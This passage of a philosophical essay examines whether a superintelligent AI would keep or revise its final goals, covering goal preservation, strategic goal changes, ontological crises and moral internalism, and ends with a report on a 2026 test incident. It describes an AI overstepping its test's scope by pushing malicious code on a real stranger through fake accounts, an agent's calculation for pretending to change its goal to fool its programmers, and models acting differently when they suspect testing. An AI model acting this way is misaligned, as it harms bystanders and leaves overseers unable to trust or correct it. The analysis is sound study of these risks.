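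The objection is strongest when an agent arranges the change in advance. Suppose Marian takes a pill at noon that will remove her goal at midnight. For twelve hours, she wants a blue wall and has made sure that there won't be one. If she instead just stopped wanting a blue wall, there might be no moment when she both had the goal and was choosing to give it up. An AI that rewrites its own code seems more like Marian taking the pill, because it chooses the change while its old goal still governs what it does.

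The two sides also disagree about what counts as failure. Ronya could count in two ways:

| What Ronya counts | If she keeps her goal | If she abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| Times she turns down cake | 0 | 1 |
| Times she fails at a goal she has at that moment | 0 | 0 |

She should keep her goal by the first count, but by the second it makes no difference whether she does. The paperclip agent uses the first kind of count, since its utility is the number of paperclips, regardless of who makes them or what the agent wants by then. In the ten-day example, switching to pebbles would never make the agent fail at a goal it had at the time, but it would result in 1,000 fewer paperclips. So the agent keeps its goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

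If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent can abandon a final goal without violating instrumental rationality, so we can't expect an agent to preserve its goals just because it is rational. They accept that an agent that keeps its goal is usually more likely to achieve it, and they don't argue that keeping a goal is irrational or predict that AIs will drop their goals. An AI might still keep its goal because of how people built it. Its designers might have made the goal unchangeable, or training might have produced an agent that cares about its goal in a way that includes wanting to keep it.

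Their argument also sets aside some reasons people have for keeping their goals. Someone who stops pursuing friendship or health may end up worse off, so she has a reason to keep those goals apart from instrumental rationality. An AI may have no well-being to lose, in which case it would lack this kind of reason.

### Changing a goal for strategic reasons

An agent that values the future by its present goal will sometimes serve that goal better by giving it up. Bostrom mentions that storing part of a utility function can take more resources than that part is worth. If the paperclip agent has a long rule about antique paperclips and will probably never see one, it could delete the rule to save memory. He also points out that other agents may treat an agent differently depending on its goals.

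Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They think an AI will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to help by the standard of its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see what its goal is.

They illustrate this with a game between an AI and a woman called Alice, to which we can add some numbers. Suppose Alice runs a power station. The paperclip agent can make 1,000 paperclips with her help and 300 without it. It offers her a reward that would reduce its output by 200 paperclips, but once she has helped, it would make more paperclips by keeping the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the agent made keeping its word one of its final goals, and Alice could check that it had, she would agree.

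- Leave its goal alone: 300
- Add the goal of keeping its word: 1,000 − 200 = 800

Its old goal therefore gives it a reason to adopt a new one. The agent can have the same kind of reason when it makes a threat. Punishing Alice for refusing would leave the agent worse off, so she won't believe it would punish her unless it makes revenge one of its final goals. An agent that fears blackmail could likewise give itself an enormous penalty for giving in.

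An agent that expects to deal with Alice many times may not need to change its goal, because it has a reputation to protect. But Miller and colleagues note that its reputation is a weaker guarantee if it can rewrite its goals, because it could cheat her and then change its goal to win back people's trust.

Häggström describes a more drastic case. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the paperclip maker obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. It can't just pretend to do so, because its captor can read the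 code.

The result depends partly on how the agent makes decisions. According to Häggström, it follows from the two classical versions of decision theory, but apparently not from functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. One purpose of functional decision theory is to protect agents from blackmail, since others have less reason to threaten a machine if they know it would refuse any ultimatum.

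In all these cases, the agent is judging means to an end, as Schmidtz's surgeon did, so a purely instrumental agent could make the same changes if it could edit its code.

Strategic changes to an agent's goal could still make people safer. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker that fears its programmers will turn it off. It knows they won't believe a promise, so it changes its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it adds the wishes of the rest of humanity and makes its code easier to read, and it no longer wants to overpower everyone by the time it could.

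But this machine would have done even better by its original goal if it had fooled people until it was strong enough to resist them. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it fools them, none if they catch it and turn it off, and 500 if it really changes its goal. With p as its chance of fooling them, it should pretend when:

p × 1,000 > 500

The agent should pretend to change its goal if its chance of fooling people is above 50%. Whether it really changes its goal therefore depends on how well people can tell a real change from a fake one. Telling them apart is difficult with neural networks, which usually have no separate utility function to inspect.

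People also have bargaining power only while the AI needs something from them. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly becomes by far the most powerful agent to keep its goal, because it wouldn't need to worry about how others treat it. They expect it to change its goal somewhat if a few other agents are strong enough to matter. Many equally matched AIs might have to compete so hard that each gives up almost all of its original goal. The AIs would end up with nearly the same goals, suited mainly to surviving and influencing one another, and those goals needn't be kind to humans.

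Miller and colleagues present these cases as exceptions only to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal in every environment. The cases don't contradict the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

### When the world turns out to be different

So far the agent has known what its goal means. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens when an agent's ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world, changes and its goal no longer fits. Suppose a machine that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it has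 to work out what its goal refers to before it can plan.

De Blanc points out that an agent that can't update its ontology isn't very powerful, so an AI that could overpower humanity will probably face an ontological crisis at some point.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, as with AIXI's reward. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate.

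He proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. A computer program looks for the translation that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what each move does and what the agent will see. The best result from ten runs was this:

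| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end matches the old right end, so the agent goes to place 5, as most people would expect.

The answer is less obvious with a slightly different goal. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in place 3 of the old corridor, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor, these are different places. De Blanc's translation gives place 4 a utility of 1 and place 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent would go to place 4. If its designer had been counting from the left, that would be the wrong place. The old goal doesn't determine which description mattered, because both described the same place in the old corridor.

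De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for certain models and takes too much computing power for large ones. His program found different translations depending on where it started.

Häggström's criterion can't resolve such a crisis either. Suppose the paperclip agent discovers that it lives in a computer simulation and has to decide whether simulated paperclips count. It could make 1,000 simulated paperclips, or try to influence the people outside the simulation, which would produce ten physical paperclips on average.

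| Plan | If simulated paperclips count | If only physical ones count |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1,000 | 0 |
| Influence the people outside | 0 | 10 |

If the agent asks which interpretation would lead to more paperclips, each one comes out ahead by its own definition of a paperclip. The agent could give each interpretation some weight, but then it would have to decide how many simulated paperclips are worth one physical paperclip, and its old goal doesn't specify that either.

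So the agent needs some standard besides its goal. This could be a fixed rule, such as de Blanc's rule of matching its old and new models of the world as closely as possible, which the agent could follow without asking whether paperclips are worth having. De Blanc also suggests studying how people handle similar crises. A person who loses her belief in an afterlife may have to reconsider what it means to look after her parents, and she will probably draw on other things she cares about. An agent that wants only paperclips has no other values to draw on, and might choose an interpretation of its goal that its designers would find bizarre. But as with any vague goal, it could seek power first and decide later what counts as a paperclip.

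## Could reflection lead such an agent to moral ends?

An agent that judges possible goals only by its present goal will usually keep that goal. But Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be able to ask whether paperclips are worth making at all, as people can. That ability would protect people only if the agent reached the right answer and acted on it in time.

### What would have to be true

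Häggström names three conditions that would together lead a superintelligent paperclip maker to give up its goal for a moral one:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
- Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what these truths are.
- Moral internalism, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths will act on them.

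He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order." He accepts that if it holds, most of his reasons for expecting an AI to keep its goal fail. He doubts that it does, and remarks on how benign such a universe would be. Its laws would allow intelligence to exist and also guarantee that anything intelligent enough would try to move the world away from what is bad.

Human survival depends on a fourth condition, that the moral truths favor it. Since all four have to hold, their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone thinks there is a 65% chance that moral truths exist. If they do, she gives an 80% chance that a superintelligence could learn them, then a 40% chance that it would act on them, and finally an 80% chance that they favor human survival:

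0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 17%

Even someone who gave each condition a 90% chance would give only a 66% chance that all of them hold. These numbers are invented, and reflection might make an AI harmless in some way that doesn't involve moral truths. But being confident in moral realism isn't enough to be confident that reflection would make an AI safe.

### Would a moral AI leave people in charge?

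Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI causes human extinction by acting morally. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure minus pain. An AI that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium," the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce far less pleasure than the same amount of hedonium would, so the AI would replace us with it.

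Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all the accessible universe becomes hedonium, but people keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. However, an AI that always acted on hedonistic utilitarianism would refuse, because converting the preserve too would produce more pleasure. People could have their preserve only if they could give the AI other values, and they couldn't do that if knowing the moral truth always made an AI act on it.

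Many philosophers reject hedonistic utilitarianism, and a morality that gave everyone a right to life would forbid this plan. But a gentler morality could still lead an AI to overpower humanity without killing anyone. People fight wars, keep billions of animals in factory farms, and let children die of diseases that are cheap to treat. An AI that cared about all this might take lasting control because it thought it could do better. Moral truths would rule this out only if they also favored letting people govern themselves.

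Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon similarly think it would then be odd to call extinction a "risk." They may be right about what we should want, but this wouldn't make a takeover less likely.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

Dung doubts that moral knowledge alone would motivate a superintelligence to act. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no motive to stop making them, however well it understood ethics.

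One objection is that people do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung offers two replies. People's true final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Or people may be different from AI systems, whose goals often come from a training process that doesn't depend on their reasoning. The second reply is more convincing, because a woman who gives up her career to care for refugees seems to have changed some of her final goals, even though her biological drives are the same.

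The more serious objection comes from moral internalism. Dung considers a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason or is motivated to do it. He cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, answered as follows:

| View | Accept or lean toward it | Prefer the opposite view | Other |
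|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65% | 26% | 11% |
| Moral internalism | 41% | 45% | 17% |

If the answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would accept both views. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Philosophers' opinions are only modest evidence about what is true.

Most internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's condition requires. A man can sincerely judge that he ought to visit his mother, feel some desire to go, and still stay at home to watch football. Many internalists say only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, or it might have a little moral motivation and a much stronger desire for paperclips.

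To make his task harder, Dung assumes that the strong version is true. He then asks what it implies about amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. For example, a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but they deny that she is making genuine moral judgments. On their view, when she says that lying is wrong, she may mean only that it is what other people call "wrong."

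Strong internalism allows that a superintelligence could say killing was wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the AI's statement wasn't a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

On strong internalism, an AI that isn't motivated to act morally hasn't really made a moral judgment. Moral knowledge then guarantees motivation, but we can no longer assume that a machine will gain moral knowledge just by becoming more intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who tries to derive safety from the meaning of "moral judgment."

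But some philosophers make a claim about rational agents, not just about words. Müller and Cannon cite Kant's view that more rational beings have better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it. A Kantian could say that an AI that recognizes a moral reason and ignores it is failing as a reasoner. Dung could respond that an AI might be irrational in this way and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. To rule that out, the Kantian would need to show that the failure would also impair the AI's other reasoning, as Railton suspected ethical insensitivity would.

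Müller and Cannon say that a defender of the standard argument needs support for assuming that a superintelligence would lack moral motivation, since several traditions in ethics hold that really knowing what is right provides some motivation to do it. They also point out that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

This last point seems right, but it makes the standard argument easier to defend. To conclude that there is a risk, it is enough to show that a superintelligence could have one dangerous goal and that its moral insight might not stop it from pursuing that goal. One doesn't need the stronger claim that almost any goal could go with almost any level of intelligence.

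### Does the danger depend on relativism?

Someone might instead defend the orthogonality thesis by saying that no goal is better than any other. On this view, reflection on final goals is an illusion, because an agent can judge one goal better than another only by some further goal.

Müller and Cannon answer that this position undermines the warning it is supposed to support. People who hold it would have to say that human extinction is a risk "in my ethics" but might be good in someone else's, and that there is no way to discuss who is right.

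Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly skeptical of moral realism but discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He also mentions the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the usual forms of moral realism but is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies. People who disagree about the nature of morality can still argue from the many values they share, including the wish to stay alive, which nearly all of them have.

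The standard argument doesn't depend on relativism. If Dung is right, a superintelligence could know objective moral truths and not act on them. Müller and Cannon's reply therefore works against a relativist who thinks reflection on goals is impossible, but not against someone who thinks such reflection is possible but won't necessarily change an AI's goals.

### The case for expecting better goals

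The idea that intelligence and morality go together has some intuitive appeal. In a summary of his argument, Dung recounts computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Most outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, though there were exceptions, perhaps most strikingly the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Perhaps the abilities that made the others good at science also helped them see through Nazi ideology.

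This is weak evidence about machines. Many of these scientists were Jewish and had lost their jobs, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime. Two Nobel Prize winners in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, actively supported it. The scientists who objected on moral grounds presumably cared about other people already, so their intelligence may have helped them apply values they had acquired in some other way.

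A moral realist can also compare ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a number, yet people discover truths about numbers by reasoning, and an AI able to overpower humanity would know a great deal of mathematics. If it could discover mathematical truths, it seems arbitrary to say it couldn't discover moral ones.

The comparison with mathematics makes it more plausible that an AI could learn moral truths. An agent that gets its mathematics wrong will build bridges that fall down, so it has a reason to correct its mistakes whatever its goal is. But the paperclip agent may make just as many paperclips if it is wrong about whether people matter. Even if it followed an ethical argument out of curiosity, as a mathematician follows a proof with no practical use, it would still need some reason to act on the conclusion.

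The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), tries to explain how reasoning could affect an AI's goals themselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Goals that are good for people are too complex to write down in advance, so an AI would have to learn them.
2. An AI that is learning its final goals has to reason about them, which means looking for the goals that fit together best.
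3. There is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, and a superintelligence would see this especially clearly.
- Conclusion: The AI's search for coherent goals could take in other agents' goals too, and so become ethical reasoning.

Suppose an AI runs as thousands of copies, each learning from different experiences. The copies will come to want slightly different things, and the AI will have to find a plan that serves them all reasonably well. It is then already balancing the goals of somewhat different agents, so it may be hard to justify giving no weight to the goals of people.

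This is one of the better arguments for optimism, because the AI would come to care about other agents' goals by working out its own, without having to discover a moral truth and then find a motive to care about it. But there can be a difference without a sharp line, as there is between the top of a hill and the plain around it. The AI could also make its goals coherent by dropping its concern for people, particularly if that concern was already weak. And the argument doesn't apply to an agent with only one simple goal, such as making paperclips.

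Another philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig, challenges the idea that an agent can't rationally change its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that this idea rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world.

A small child may want more than anything to please Santa Claus. When she learns that he doesn't exist, the goal stops making sense to her, and she gives it up without asking whether doing so would please him less. An AI's goal also depends on concepts from its understanding of the world, so the AI might outgrow its goal in a similar way. De Blanc's method for translating a goal into a new model of the world assumes that the new model contains something that corresponds to the goal, and sometimes it may not.

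Totschnig's argument is a good reason to doubt that a very capable AI would keep one goal forever, but it isn't a reason to expect the next goal to be better. An AI that can abandon the goal of making paperclips can also abandon the goal of looking after people, so designers who managed to give it a good goal couldn't be sure that the goal would last.

### Do complex abilities require particular goals?

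Dung thinks critics of the orthogonality thesis should instead try to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. He leaves open whether they could show this for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

Only some rewards can produce a capable machine. Dung mentions that rewards can't be too sparse. Suppose engineers reward an untrained machine only when it has built a working paperclip factory. If this takes 20 correct steps, and the machine has a one in ten chance of guessing each one, it will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward to learn from. The engineers will have to reward it for something easier first, such as predicting what will happen next or completing short tasks, and it may come to value these things for their own sake.

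A machine that wants only paperclips may be much harder to produce than the thought experiments suggest, but a capable machine still might not be kind. If broad ability comes from rewarding accurate predictions and finished tasks, those are the most natural goals for the machine to acquire. Critics of this view would need evidence that a machine couldn't become so capable without also learning to care about people.

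The question is also harder for machines that learn in other ways. Dung cites the view that a system trained only to imitate examples can't have goals. If so, its abilities don't depend on any particular goal, though developers might still give it one later.

### Several stable goals

The debate so far might suggest that reflection either leaves an AI's goal alone or leads it to the one true morality. Häggström describes a wider range of possibilities, which Stuart Armstrong pointed out to him. Think of an AI's final goal as a point on a map of possible goals, which may move as the AI reflects. The question is where it can come to rest:

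- If the orthogonality thesis is right, it can rest almost anywhere.
- If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, it can rest in only one place.
- If the AI never stops revising its goal, there is no resting place at all.
- Otherwise, there may be some limited number of resting places.

A small invented model shows how having several resting places could matter. Suppose an AI gives a weight w to people's welfare and the remaining weight, 1 − w, to paperclips. It is uncomfortable with being torn between them, so each time it reflects, it shifts toward whichever it already cares about more. One rule that does this is:

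new w = 3w² − 2w³

| Starting weight on people | After one reflection | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three AIs use the same rule and reason equally well, but one ends up caring about almost nothing except paperclips. A resting place's "basin of attraction" is the set of starting points that lead to it. Häggström says that if there are several resting places, the main task for AI safety researchers will be to find out which are good and make sure that an AI starts in the basin of a good one.

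That might be easier than giving an AI exactly the right goal, since in this model 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same result. But designers who aimed for 0.6 and got 0.4 would have made a disastrous mistake, and the AI's own reflection would make it worse. Häggström notes that even the Tall Order might allow several resting places if the true morality sometimes permits more than one choice.

This intermediate view seems at least as plausible as either extreme. People sometimes abandon goals after reflecting on them, especially goals that rest on false beliefs or conflict with one another. But some people think very hard about their lives and become monks, while others think just as hard and have large families. Reflection would probably have some effect on an AI's goals, but it probably wouldn't lead every possible mind to the same ones.

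### Reflection after the damage

Even an AI whose reflection would eventually lead it to care about people might not reflect soon enough. In his online discussion with Müller and Cannon, Byrnes imagines a Go-playing AI with no particular interest in ethics. It destroys all life, fills the galaxies with supercomputers, and proves every possible theorem about Go. After 30 million years, it stops to think and concludes that Go didn't matter. Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to change its mind even then, but he points out that people could still be in danger if it did.

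The ability to judge ends would protect people only if the AI used it early and let the result govern what it did. Müller and Cannon could reply that a sensible agent would reflect before doing anything it couldn't undo. If an AI expects to exist for a billion years, a year of thinking about its goal takes up only a billionth of its time. But this gives an agent good reason to wait only if it already wants to know whether its goal is worth having. The paperclip agent doesn't, and it might expect rivals to overtake it during the year.

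### Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, an AI system failed to act on a judgment it could make. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

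In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty."

The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so it might simply have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation that couldn't affect anyone. Before each replay, they gave the model a summary of its work so far, along with up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

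With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it carried on the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, while the information about harm did not. This suggests that being told what not to do influenced Mythos 5 more than its own ability to recognize harm did. The result also fits Dung's claim that a system can give the right moral answer without being motivated by it.

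However, Mythos 5 may not have made the same judgment while working as it did when asked. It often concluded for bad, sometimes circular, reasons that its target was simulated. For example, it argued that a responsible test would never involve attacking a stranger, so the target couldn't be a stranger. It used a reasonable moral belief about the test's designers to excuse its own behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning," because the bad arguments they found always supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that helped it finish tasks, though their evidence for this is indirect. On this interpretation, Mythos 5 wasn't much like Dung's professor, who knows she is doing wrong and doesn't care. An agent completely indifferent to harm would not have needed to persuade itself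 that nobody would get hurt. But the model also often attacked without mentioning harm, so concern about harm can't explain everything it did.

A single case like this can refute the claim that any system able to recognize a harmful act will avoid it, but it doesn't show that judgment never governs conduct, or that it wouldn't in a much more capable mind. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the effects of an attack, not whether finishing its task was worthwhile, so it wasn't judging its ends. And they had to rely on what the model wrote, which may not have revealed how it reached its decisions.

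They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
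| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rates rose from each OpenAI model to the next, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. They should have fallen for both companies if greater capability by itself made models act more morally. When Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, so a more capable version might have gone further. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

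Anthropic's later models did much better, and they declined to attack mainly because it would be harmful or out of scope. Better training may have brought their conduct into line with their judgment. But they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training. If the models held back because they thought they were being tested, they might behave differently once they believed that nobody was checking or could stop them.
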